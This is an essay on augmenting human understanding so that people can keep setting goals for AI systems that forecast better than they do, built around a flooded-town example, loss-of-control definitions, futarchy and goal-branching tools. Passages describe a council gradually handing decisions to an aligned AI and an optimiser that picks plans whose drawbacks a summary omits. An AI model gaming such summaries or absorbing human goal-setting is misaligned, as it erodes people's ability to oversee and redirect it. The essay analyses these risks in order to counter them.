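# Augmenting human understanding so that people can keep setting goals for AI systems that foresee more than they do

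## The problem: choosing goals when the machine foresees more than you do

AI systems increasingly predict the consequences of plans more accurately than the people who have to choose between those plans. Human augmentation aims to improve people's understanding and judgment so that they can keep deciding what such systems should pursue. The idea predates modern AI, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote in 1962 about augmenting human intellect with tools and methods. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) reports an example from Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, in which a phone annoys its owner by interrupting during a call. If the phone predicts the consequences of interruptions much better than the owner does, asking the owner whether it should have interrupted may give the wrong answer. Christiano's remedy was to have other AI systems do most of the evaluating, with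 a shrinking role for the human trainers. Augmentation instead tries to improve the human's ability to evaluate.

Suppose a coastal town floods more often than it used to, and its council asks an AI system for plans. The system proposes three. Plan A builds a barrier against the sea, Plan B moves the most exposed homes inland, and Plan C restores wetlands along the shore and raises the houses behind them. For each plan, it predicts decades ahead how often water will enter the streets, what the town will pay and which families will leave. It is far better at this than any resident, including the town's engineer, and nobody has reason to think it dishonest. But the residents still have to choose, and they can accept every prediction and want different plans. One resident would put up with a wet ground floor every few winters to stay on the street where she grew up, while her neighbour never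 wants to think about the sea again.

The town faces two tasks, goal-setting and consequence modelling. Goal-setting is deciding, and later revising, which outcomes to pursue. For example, the town has to decide whether dry streets matter more than keeping the neighbourhood together. Consequence modelling is predicting what would follow from each available plan. A proposal is a plan that an AI system puts forward, along with its predicted consequences. An assistant is an AI system that helps a person understand or choose, and it may or may not be the system that made the proposal.

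Understanding means a grasp good enough to explain, predict, challenge and revise. It differs from knowing that a claim is true. A resident may know from the proposal that the barrier would hurt the fishing, but if she doesn't know why, she can't tell whether a different gate would solve the problem. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, similarly define understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp that supports reasoning and revision. They add that how much is enough depends on who needs it and for what, so the engineer and the shopkeeper can both understand Plan C adequately without knowing the same things. Whether an explanation is true does not depend on who needs it or why, so an explanation that satisfies everyone at the meeting can still be false.

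Augmentation means improving a person's ability to understand and judge, through tools, teaching, working methods or changes to the brain. Deference means adopting a conclusion or plan because a trusted source recommends it, without understanding the reasons. A person has authorship of a goal when it comes from their own values and judgement. Deference and authorship can coexist, as when a resident defers entirely about tides but her wish to stay is still her own. But a recommended plan mixes predictions with priorities, so someone who defers about the whole plan defers about both.

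### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to keep, whereas most discussion of losing control to AI concerns systems that escape human constraints. It defines control as the ability to "set and get goals", where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. To count as control, the goals must be plausibly attainable, which rules out travelling faster than light. The person or group must achieve them reliably, which rules out planning to win the lottery. The outcome must also not be a foregone conclusion, which rules out wanting the sun to rise.

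Chin and colleagues' definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal, which need not be a machine. In the flood case, the town is the entity, and the AI, the budget and the building crews make up the system. The town is in control if it can form attainable goals and the whole system reliably achieves them.

Now assume that the AI is aligned, meaning that it faithfully pursues what the residents want as well as it can work that out. The second half of control then looks secure, but the residents can still lose the first. In the first year the council reads the proposals closely and argues about them. It picks the barrier, and the barrier works. The system then makes proposals for the coast road and the school. Council members' objections turn out to be mistaken, so they learn to raise fewer. After some years the system infers the town's priorities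 mostly from past approvals, and the council mostly approves what the system proposes. The streets are dry and nobody has lied, but when the town's circumstances change, no one on the council can say what the town should want instead or which alternatives were ever possible.

Chin and colleagues would count this as a loss of control. The first of their four ways of losing control is being unable to set or re-set goals. This includes partial cases, such as losing the ability in one domain, and cases in which an entity can no longer change the goals it has. They also hold that such losses can happen without superintelligence, and that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

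If the residents care about setting their own goals, it seems that a truly aligned system would notice and protect their ability to do so. Augmentation might then be something a well-aligned system provides, rather than a rival to alignment. But this depends on the residents still caring, and on their being able to tell when the ability is slipping. Chin and colleagues treat alignment as a fit between lower-level goals and higher-level ones. Alignment in this sense can make the machine's work serve the town's aim, but the town must have an aim first.

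The definition also links setting goals to getting them more closely than the phrase "set and get" suggests. To set *plausibly attainable* goals, the town must know roughly what is attainable, and it now learns this largely from the AI system. Residents who have never heard that wetlands can weaken a storm surge cannot make a living shoreline their goal. The definition does not require authorship, meaning that a goal comes from a person's own values. Chin and colleagues treat goal-setting functionally, so a company, or an AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, can count as setting goals.

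### What understanding is for when the machine is right

The usual argument for keeping people involved is that they catch mistakes, and it weakens as machines make fewer of them. Zhu, Lu and Ding, of the Australian research organisation CSIRO, therefore consider a task that an AI system performs and checks more reliably without human help. They wrote shortly after OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, when mathematicians were already worrying that solutions might pile up faster than anyone could understand them. Zhu and colleagues argue that human understanding still serves four purposes.

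Reflective agency means working out what to pursue and why one's preferences might change. For example, a person might learn what different careers would involve and reconsider which to aim for. In the flooded town, a resident who first supported the barrier might discover, while exploring Plan C, that she hated being caught unprepared but never much minded a little water. Her goal would have changed even though no prediction was wrong.

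The familiar purpose of understanding is effective action, meaning reaching a goal one has already accepted, which includes finding and repairing faults. An engineer who understands why a pump failed can fix it and recognise the next failure earlier. As machines improve, people need understanding less for this purpose. Zhu and colleagues treat the complete disappearance of human correction as a limiting case, useful mainly because it makes the other purposes easier to see.

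Collective governance concerns choices that people make together. Residents need to know who has the authority to decide, who bears the risk, and which official will answer for the result. Under Plan B, the families who move carry a burden that the families uphill do not. Even if all residents knew exactly what they wanted, they would need some understanding of one another's reasons to agree on a plan they could accept. Zhu and colleagues caution that understanding does not by itself resolve a conflict of values or make a decision legitimate.

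Epistemic value is the value of understanding something for its own sake. For example, someone may simply want to know how a salt marsh weakens waves.

The paper supports this classification with reasoning and two hypothetical cases. It does not measure whether anyone understood more or chose better. Zhu and colleagues allow that the list may be incomplete, that understanding takes time and money, and that delegation is sometimes better. Reflective agency is the purpose that matters most for goal-setting. It is also the one that greater machine accuracy does least to replace, because the people whose goals are at stake need the understanding themselves, and the resident cannot learn what she minds about flooding from a more accurate flood forecast.

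### How far AI consequence modelling has come

Weather forecasting offers the clearest record of machine foresight, because every forecast can be checked within days. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the consensus aids, or blends of several models, that its specialists consult. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The system now generates a thousand scenarios for each storm, up from fifty a year earlier. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it also beat the center's official track forecasts through early September 2026, by as much as 30% at five days, and roughly matched them on storm strength.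 Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that when Hurricane Isaias approached in October, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

People still issue the forecasts. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, gave reasons in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Individual models can swing wildly from one run to the next, so specialists judge which ones best capture a given storm, and they use live aircraft and satellite data to determine its current structure. The track record weakens this as an argument about accuracy, because specialists produce the official forecast and the model has been beating it.

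Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, seems to have the better argument. Evacuations are costly, and officials find it hard to act on a forecast that jumps every six hours, so the center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness. During Hurricane Lowell in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its predicted track shifted back and forth before it settled, while the official forecast moved gradually east. How much accuracy to trade for steadiness depends on what the forecasts are for. People who know how an evacuation order affects a town set that goal, even if a programmer could presumably build the smoothing into software.

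The model's makers also cannot fully explain why it is accurate. Specialists had long thought that good intensity forecasts required very fine spatial detail. Google DeepMind's model uses a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, which the company describes as a hundred times coarser than in traditional models. The company says that how the model predicts so accurately at that resolution is an open research question.

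Forecasts of political and economic events are closer to what the town needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

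Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human baseline dates from 2024, and its superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better. A database could settle many of the questions. An earlier model's forecasts almost perfectly tracked the market prices it was shown, so it may have copied them.

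A newer contest answers the first objection because it uses live opponents. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the margin had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. So the best human forecasters are still level with the machines, or slightly ahead, on questions that resolve within months. This doesn't help the town much, because its residents are not professional forecasters and could not hire ten of them for every decision.

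A flood plan calls for a slightly different skill, predicting what *would* happen under each of several actions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested something similar in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate how Americans would respond to the materials used in 70 survey experiments, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. But answering a survey is very different from living behind a flood barrier for thirty years, and none of these tests covers consequences that take decades to appear. The town's all-seeing system is still an extrapolation from them, though no longer a far-fetched one.

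### Augmentation and its alternative

Decision makers need more than a probability, even a perfect one. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, observes that they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

There are four broad ways to give people that understanding. Tools for thought let a person compare possible futures and see how they change when an assumption changes. Teaching, including by AI tutors, passes on some of what the system has worked out. In a cyborg workflow, a person steers a language model step by step instead of delegating the whole task, and so sees the choices made along the way. Cognitive enhancement tries to improve the brain's own abilities with drugs, stimulation, implants or genetic means. The alternative to all four is deference, which takes little effort and is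 often sensible. A family that drives inland on the hurricane center's warning defers about where the storm will go but still chooses its own goal, to stay alive. The council that adopts Plan B because the system ranked it first also defers about how much a street full of old neighbours is worth. If that becomes a habit, the result is a decision handoff, in which AI systems in practice make the decisions that people formally approve.

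## What a person has to understand in order to choose

The obvious way for a council to use the system's forecasts without adopting its priorities is to split the work. Residents would say what they want, the system would work out how to get it, and nobody on the council would need to understand wetlands. The idea predates capable AI, and two authors have developed it in enough detail for it to be tested.

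### Ends from people, means from experts

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher (not the Paul Christiano of the phone example), set out a division of labour between citizens and experts in a 2012 chapter of Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems*. Most citizens have jobs and families and cannot follow policy research, so he has them choose society's basic aims and leaves experts, officials and legislators to work out the means and the consequences. Basic aims are everything people value for its own sake, including limits on what the state may do, plus the trade-offs between those values. He argues that citizens are in charge if they choose these aims and the rest of the system faithfully pursues them.

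His main reason is that people come to understand their own values and interests largely by living their lives, and no one learns hydrology that way. Christiano (2015) later added, in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, that modern societies have no publicly accepted standard for deciding who is a moral expert. He also required that the aims be reasonably determinate and that citizens decide how to trade them off when they conflict. If the flooded town wants both dry streets and an intact neighbourhood, it has to say how much of one it would give up for the other.

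The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical split, which he named futarchy, in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). Elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare, W, and oversee its measurement afterward. Speculators bet on which policies will raise it. Suppose W runs from 0 to 1 and someone proposes a policy N. Traders buy and sell an asset that will pay W dollars, and the exchange cancels all trades if the government does not adopt N. A price of 60 cents then means that traders expect W to be about 0.6 if N is adopted, written E(W | N). A second market estimates welfare under the status quo, E(W | Q). If the first estimate is clearly higher, N becomes law.

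An accurate AI forecaster could replace or outbid the speculators without changing the structure. In his manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson writes that the scheme could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think would achieve it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the definition of W. But Hanson's evidence is about the betting. He cites a comparison in which betting markets beat major national polls 451 times out of 596 at predicting US presidential results. This does not show whether representatives can write down what people value. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that he wanted to reform how democracies aggregate information and "leave the value part alone".

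### What citizens need to hear back

Even under Christiano's scheme, citizens need some information from the experts, which he expects to reach them through a chain of people whose knowledge overlaps. An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to everyone else. Each explanation leaves something out, and Christiano acknowledges that the most serious loss is whatever a listener would need to make a reasoned choice between rival theories. He accepts that a politician may pick one respectable theory over another for no good reason, though the experts have at least filtered out the bad ones. The experts are also supposed to stay useful because they share aims with the people they advise, compete with other experts, and suffer if colleagues catch them in an error.

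Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, objected that the system might work perfectly while citizens had no idea whether it did. She asked that citizens have evidence for relying on the experts, such as signs that the mechanisms are in place, but not that they evaluate the experts' theories. Christiano had resisted this point because he thought it would force citizens to learn what experts know. He conceded it after coming to agree that competition and sanctions can also warn citizens who lack that knowledge when something is wrong.

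The alarm bells suit AI systems less well. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that current AI systems have no reputation at stake in their claims and that nobody can sanction them as a profession sanctions its members, although people can hold the developers to account. Competition between rival systems might partly make up for this. But even if it made up for it fully, and residents knew that the forecasts were sound and that the system was pursuing the aims they gave it, they could still choose badly because of what they did not see when they set those aims.

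### Choosing from a summary

In a simple model of this choice, let x be a complete outcome, including water levels, costs, who lives where and everything else that follows. For each plan a, the system supplies p(x|a), the probability of each outcome if the town adopts that plan. A resident's values give each outcome a score, u(x). If she could take all of this in, she would calculate each plan's average score, V(a) = Σ p(x|a) u(x), and choose the plan with the highest.

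A person can't read millions of outcomes, so she sees a summary s(x) of each outcome x and picks the plan that looks best from the summaries. Her loss is V(best plan) − V(plan she picks), where V scores a plan by her full values. The loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever the same plan ranks first on both the summaries and the full outcomes, even if the summaries omit nearly everything.

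Suppose the system summarizes each flood plan as a net benefit in millions of dollars, and that figure leaves out the households that would have to move. Residents count each household moved as a loss of $0.5 million.

| | Plan A (barrier) | Plan B (move inland) | Plan C (wetlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 120 | 160 | 100 |
| Households moved | 20 | 140 | 0 |
| Total at 0.5 per household | 110 | 90 | 100 |
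| Total at 1.2 per household | 96 | −8 | 100 |

At 0.5 million per household, the barrier is worth 110 million to a resident and Plan B is worth 90 million. If she sees only the net benefits, she picks Plan B and loses 20 million, even though every figure she saw was correct. The summary showed Plan B ahead by 40 million, but it left out the moves, which take 70 million off Plan B's value and only 10 million off the barrier's.

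The same arithmetic shows that the loss can never exceed the difference that the omitted facts make between the best plan and the chosen one. A summary can therefore safely omit anything that affects all the plans about equally. If every plan means two years of noisy building work, people can choose without being told about the noise.

In the model, trade-offs also need not be as determinate as Christiano demands. Plan B is best if residents put the cost of a move below a third of a million, the barrier is best between a third of a million and one million, and Plan C is best above that. A resident who puts the cost at 0.4 million and a neighbour who puts it at 0.9 million disagree by more than a factor of two, but both want the barrier. So rough answers about people's values are often enough, provided people know which questions the choice depends on.

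### When learning a consequence changes the goal

Someone at the meeting asks who the 140 households are. They are all from one old neighbourhood, where people have looked after each other's children for three generations, and the 20 households in the path of the barrier belong to it too. Residents had been picturing scattered houses, and they now put the cost of moving a household at 1.2 million. The barrier's value falls to 96 and Plan B's to minus 8, so Plan C ranks first with 100, although no forecast has changed.

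Before they saw the plans, the residents may not have settled what a neighbourhood is worth, since few people ever have reason to. They may not have known, for example, whether they mind losing any neighbour or only mind the neighbourhood ceasing to exist. If it is only the second, the higher figure applies to Plan B alone, the barrier's figure stays at 110, and the barrier wins after all. Sometimes, though, people surely have settled the question already. In that case their goal hasn't changed. The 0.5 million was a poor estimate, based on a summary that left out the neighbourhood, and an assistant that knew the residents' values well enough could have used 1.2 million from the start.

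Heidari and Mohseni defend a version of this view for science. They argue that even if an AI understood human values perfectly, it should not choose a community's research questions. In their view, people settle what matters by deliberating rather than by discovering fixed facts about values, much as an election settles who governs even if a pollster could have named the winner. Part of this argument is about who has the authority to decide, and one could accept that part while believing that the values were there all along. The flood case supports the other part, that people form some of their values while learning what a choice would do.

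New options can have the same effect. Chin and colleagues observe that people's goals often shift when they gain the means to do more, as happens to people who become rich. A system that makes new plans possible for a town may therefore also change what its residents want.

Hanson anticipated some of this. In his proposal, representatives would build W gradually, starting from something like GDP and amending it whenever someone could point to a real or hypothetical choice that the current formula gets wrong, so they would already be learning values from consequences. He also worried that oversimplifying what people care about could have unintended results, which he called a bug in the welfare function. As a safeguard, he proposed a second market that could veto a policy if traders expected it to lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later. If traders expect the representatives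 to start counting neighbourhoods, this market would veto Plan B today.

The safeguard works only if the representatives eventually find out about the neighbourhood. If nobody ever tells them, next year's definition will omit it just as this year's does, and traders will have no reason to veto anything. Hanson's clean division of labour depends on information about consequences continuing to reach the people who define the values.

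### Can a limited mind steer a richer system?

A more general argument suggests that the town has no hope, whatever it learns. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, stated the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Suppose a sea gate has three settings and faces twelve kinds of storm, and under any given setting each storm produces a different water level. However well the operators choose, at least one setting has to serve four or more storms, so at least four different water levels remain possible. To hold the water at a single level, they would need twelve settings.

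Responses must also come in time. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, which is useless however powerful the heater. They also distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and the second has to match the environment. The council can answer only yes, no or try again, on a few evenings a year, while the AI system it faces can devise thousands of plans and tell apart millions of futures. If the council approves every plan, it has only one response in practice.

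The reply is that people can keep control at a coarse level. A householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and the heating system supplies the variety of responses needed to maintain it. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, a delivery company gives a driver a route and perhaps a bonus for punctuality, but leaves the driving to the driver. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels, from broad ideals and strategies down to routine operations, and hold that people can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. The town could likewise rule out breaking up the neighbourhood, set a limit on flooding and let the machine run the gates. Ashby's law then applies to the town and its machines together, and they may have enough variety between them.

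This seems right about means. But people who steer at a coarse level are basing their choices on a summary, so the same loss can occur. The thermostat works because temperature is most of what the householder wants from her heating, but a steady 20 degrees won't help her son if damp walls are making him ill.

A powerful system can make the loss worse. Plan B ranked first partly because the summary left out its main drawback. A system that searches ten thousand plans for the best summary score will tend to find others with drawbacks the summary leaves out. Hanson lists among the objections to futarchy that decisions would magnify measurement errors, because a policy can raise measured welfare by raising the error as well as by making people better off. He answers that businesses manage a similar problem when they pay salespeople by results. But a manager usually has some idea of the tricks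 a salesperson might try, and people may have less idea of how a system that foresees more than they do could raise its score.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them. In one scenario, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed more anteaters to kill. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Coarse instructions fail in both cases because the ants lack the concepts to identify the danger or the cure.

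How much this tells us about people depends on whether they are stuck with the concepts they have. Ants are stuck with theirs, and Conitzer deliberately sets aside any enhancement of the weaker mind beyond ordinary conversation with the stronger one. People do acquire new concepts, though it can take a long time. Christiano's example is sexual harassment. Talk that silenced women at work went on for years before anyone had developed the concept and studied the effects, and he thinks that even a society devoted to equality could have missed those effects. A summary of office life written before then would have left harassment out. The flood plans are an easier case, since every resident knows what a neighbourhood is and only had to hear that one was at stake.

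### Which facts are enough, and who chooses them

To choose well, a person needs the facts that could change which plan she ranks first. Some of these change the plans' totals under her present values. An assistant can find them by calculation, and can tell her that the choice between the barrier and Plan B depends on how much she minds moving people. Other facts would change the values themselves, as the neighbourhood did. An assistant can't work these out from her stated values, so it can only guess at them, perhaps from what has changed other people's minds.

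Whoever writes the summary therefore has a lot of influence over the decision. In the example, leaving out one row cost the town 20 million even though every figure was correct, and an adviser who wanted Plan B could have left it out on purpose. The town also can't solve the problem by fixing the list of facts in advance. Chin and colleagues sensibly say that a goal should determine what a system measures, but the residents' goal itself depended on someone asking about the households. The residents have to keep looking at consequences, adjusting their aims and asking for different facts.

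Christiano's fuller account allows for this. Besides choosing aims, citizens influence which questions experts study and point out where a theory conflicts with their long experience. A researcher who works with a particular group can learn of problems they would otherwise miss. In the town, the people who live in the 140 households are the most likely to ask about them, so they should be able to add a row to the table before the council votes.

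Heidari and Mohseni similarly say that people should set the standards by which they judge AI proposals, give reasons for what they adopt and keep real authority to reject it. They add that methods also involve value judgements, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would do serious harm. A resident might reasonably want stronger evidence for a barrier that fails all at once than for a marsh that fails slowly. They accept that full deliberation is demanding and would reserve it for important decisions, so the town can leave the pump maintenance schedule to the AI. For a choice like the flood plan, a resident can know much less than the engineer, but she needs to be able to question the summary and get an answer while she can still change her vote.

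## Tools that let a person compare more futures

Questioning a summary takes work, because someone has to find the missing facts and put them in a form that people can compare. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist Licklider describes tracking his own working hours in 1957 and finding that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six speech experiments into a common form, then saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He acknowledged that one man's record of himself is weak evidence, but he also noticed that clerical effort had largely determined which questions he tried to answer.

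Licklider proposed that computers do the preparatory work, partly by turning static equations into models that a person can run and watch. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years". He expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership between people and computers might be useful for ten years or for five hundred.

Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart argued for improving the whole system of a trained person and that person's artefacts, language and methods. He used "language" to mean both the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. A change in one part of the system can change the others. For example, Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. A writer could then put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them later and so attempt more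 complicated arguments. By the same reasoning, a flood simulator will do little to help a council whose members have no word for what they are afraid of losing and have never thought to ask for another plan.

### Branching from the goal

Most planning software compares plans under a fixed goal. Zhu and colleagues propose a way to compare goals as well. It is one of five architectural patterns (reusable solutions to a recurring design problem) in their work on understanding-first engineering. The system makes altered copies of the authorised goal, which is the one it is currently working towards. For each copy, it uses the same forecasting model to look for suitable plans and checks them against the applicable constraints. People compare the predicted consequences and either keep the goal or propose a revision, with their reasons. The system keeps working towards the old goal until whoever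 has the authority adopts a new one.

Suppose the flooded town's authorised goal counts each household moved as a loss of $0.5 million. The system keeps working to that goal, ordering surveys and pricing land, while an assistant opens two branches. The first raises the loss to $1.2 million. The second comes from a woman from the old neighbourhood, who says she could bear moving if everyone went to the same place. Her branch counts a loss of $1.2 million for each household separated from the neighbourhood and $0.2 million for each one that moves with it. The system searches again and finds Plan D, which rebuilds the whole neighbourhood on a single site inland. The site is expensive, so the plan's net benefit is $10 million lower than Plan B's.

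| $ million, except households | Plan A (barrier) | Plan B (move inland) | Plan C (wetlands) | Plan D (move together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 120 | 160 | 100 | 150 |
| Households moved | 20 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Total, authorised goal | 110 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| Total, first branch | 96 | −8 | 100 | −18 |
| Total, second branch | 96 | −8 | 100 | 122 |

Plan D comes last under both the authorised goal and the goal in the first branch, so a system pursuing either would have had no reason to propose it. In the second branch it comes first by 22 million. The residents can still turn it down, perhaps because the new site has no school or because, on reflection, 0.2 million is far too low. A remark someone makes while exploring a branch should never change the system's goal, so if the residents do want the new goal, the assistant records why and the council votes on it.

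Some evidence supports starting from goals. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites Siebert and Keeney's finding that people who begin with their objectives can come up with more varied and more effective alternatives. It also cites Bond, Carlson and Keeney's finding that people often leave out objectives they later recognise as important, even when planning strategy for an organisation. Branching carries the same risk, because a goal that nobody thinks of doesn't get a branch.

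The only support for the pattern is a hypothetical case in which a community chooses between energy output and land preservation. Zhu and colleagues suggest a sensible test for a future study, in which participants would be asked to explain the trade-off in an unfamiliar alternative and fairly describe a reason for the opposite choice, with no credit for agreeing with the winning plan.

The expected drawbacks are mostly about framing and effort. Whoever picks the branches can steer the choice, so people need contrasting options and the right to refuse them all. If people already know what they want, asking them takes less effort than showing them branches. Using one forecasting model throughout ensures that the branches differ only because of the goals. But if the model underestimates inland flooding, Plans B and D will look too good in every branch, and comparing branches won't reveal the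 error.

Existing software has some of the features needed to compare futures. With Google's What-If Tool, users can change how heavily a false alarm counts relative to a missed case and see how a classifier's best threshold shifts. LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents, lets developers copy an agent's saved state and run the copy along another path. But running the copy can repeat actions in the outside world, so a branch meant only for exploration might send a real offer for a field unless the developers block it.

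### Previewing an outcome before acting

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a simpler safeguard. A "genie", his term for an AI system that carries out one command and then waits for the next, could first predict the command's salient consequences and ask the user to confirm it. This would catch many badly worded commands. But something has to select which consequences to show, so the user is again choosing from a summary. A yes-or-no preview also tells her less than branches do, because it can reveal problems with one plan but doesn't show her alternatives she might have wanted.

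*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines previews that people could explore. The main one is called "scenario planning on tap". A user describes a situation and a proposed action, and settles a few details of the set-up. The system identifies the key actors and forces, then simulates what follows step by step. At each step, language models simulate the actors' choices, and another system, the "game master", determines what happens as a result. After hundreds of runs, the user gets the likelihoods of the main outcomes and sees where small changes could alter them. The user can also ask what would happen under a different action.

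For the town, the actors might include the families in the old neighbourhood, the insurers and the regional government. Four plans with 500 runs each would yield 2,000 futures, more than anyone will read. Residents would benefit mostly from the swing points. They might learn that Plan D works in nearly every run in which most families sign up in the first year, and fails in nearly all the others.

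Such a finding could result from a consistent bias in the game master's judgements, which would affect every run. Forethought considers checking the scenarios the hardest problem, because a scenario about 2030 can't be tested until 2030. Developers can try the method on past events or compare its near-term predictions with expert forecasts, but neither fully shows whether the scenarios capture real dynamics or are only coherent stories. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of the research organisation RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, likewise combines scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasting. People can score forecasts of near-term events while they wait for the distant ones.

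Forethought sketches two companion tools. One turns a loosely worded question about the future into several precise ones, forecasts each, and explains how the answers might miss what the person meant to ask. It would be least reliable on questions where past cases offer little guidance, which are often the ones that matter most. The other tool takes a public statement and reports the speaker's likely incentives, so a resident could check whether a firm praising the barrier hopes to build it. It would work less well when the relevant information is private, and people might hide such information more carefully once these tools became common. People with bad aims could also use all three tools. If better foresight keeps requiring more computing power, the rich will have more of it; a developer who owns land inland, for example, could run far more scenarios than the council.

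*Deep Future*, by the software developer Gordon Brander, describes an early version of the scenario tool. His prototype is an AI agent that helps a user frame a question, gathers the forces driving change, develops four or more scenarios and lists early warning signs for each. Brander reports that it does a multi-day analysis in 15 minutes, though less well than an experienced human facilitator. This is his own impression, and he gives no results from tests with users.

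A reader of Forethought's newsletter with experience in scenario planning doubted that the speed would help. The reader thought the main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while. If a machine does the exercise, decision makers may lose the skill, feel less close to future generations and settle for whichever four options the computer supplies. Someone replying for the newsletter accepted much of this and said tools should help people do more scenario planning. The reader wondered whether a busy organisation would spend the time it saved on something else.

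The objection is strong for goal-setting. The woman thought of moving together because she imagined the move, and a finished report on Plan B would not necessarily have prompted the idea. Brander himself says he likes scenario planning most for how it changes his understanding of the present. A council could get some of the benefits of both approaches by having residents name the forces and question the results while the software does the runs in between. This is close to what Licklider had in mind. Nobody has yet compared the two arrangements.

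Brander's work came out of a small funding effort. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work, between July and October 2025, on pilot projects for tools that help people reason and coordinate. According to a later reply on Forethought's newsletter, several projects were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support, but further fellowships were uncertain. *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* offered larger grants of $100,000 to $1 million, with applications open until at least 30 January 2026.

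### Making the forecasts readable

To challenge a preview, residents need some idea of why the system predicts that outcome. The forecasting model may be far too complex to show them, so in another of Zhu and colleagues' patterns, developers add a separate, simpler explanatory model. They state where it applies and link it to evidence. People can then change an input, predict the result and see whether they were right.

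Suppose the simple model is a rule that each kilometre of marsh lowers a storm surge by ten centimetres. Comparing the rule with the complex model's predictions shows whether it describes that model. But the two models could agree and both be wrong, so checking whether marshes really behave this way requires independent evidence, such as readings from tide gauges on either side of a marsh.

A simple model can also fail when people explore futures unlike the cases it was fitted to. LIME, a well-known tool of this kind, fits an interpretable model around a single prediction, and its explanation holds only close to that prediction. A rule fitted to ordinary winter storms might be badly wrong about a slow storm that keeps the marsh under water for two days. Residents who open a branch with more marsh and rarer storms would be relying on the rule outside its range, so the software should warn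 them.

The engineer needs more detail than the shopkeeper, but if the system writes their accounts separately, the accounts can become inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping one body of evidence, including assumptions and disagreements, and generating every account from it. Each account marks what it simplifies and links to the underlying material, and a change in the evidence triggers a review of every account that depends on it.

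In one of the researchers' scenarios, the public account leaves out an uncertainty that the technical account includes. Shared storage does not prevent this, so they give a named person the job of comparing the accounts and correcting or withdrawing a misleading one. Decision makers can reconsider if the correction comes before they commit. One interpretation of the shared evidence can also become the official one, so the researchers sometimes want an independent account as well. Google's NotebookLM already tailors audio summaries of the same documents to different audiences, but that alone does not ensure that the summaries keep the disagreements.

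All this reading takes time, and the AI may finish its work first. Another pattern gives human learning its own schedule, so that the system can repair a pump and an engineer can study the fault afterwards. When people need to understand something before they can make a decision, the decision has to wait. Because production may always seem more urgent than learning, Zhu and colleagues would make someone responsible for ensuring that the learning happens.

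### Keeping a record of the goal

Once residents have worked out what they want, the system has to store it, or it may go back to inferring their priorities from past approvals. Molinaro and her colleagues at Microsoft propose an explicit record that both people and AI systems can consult.

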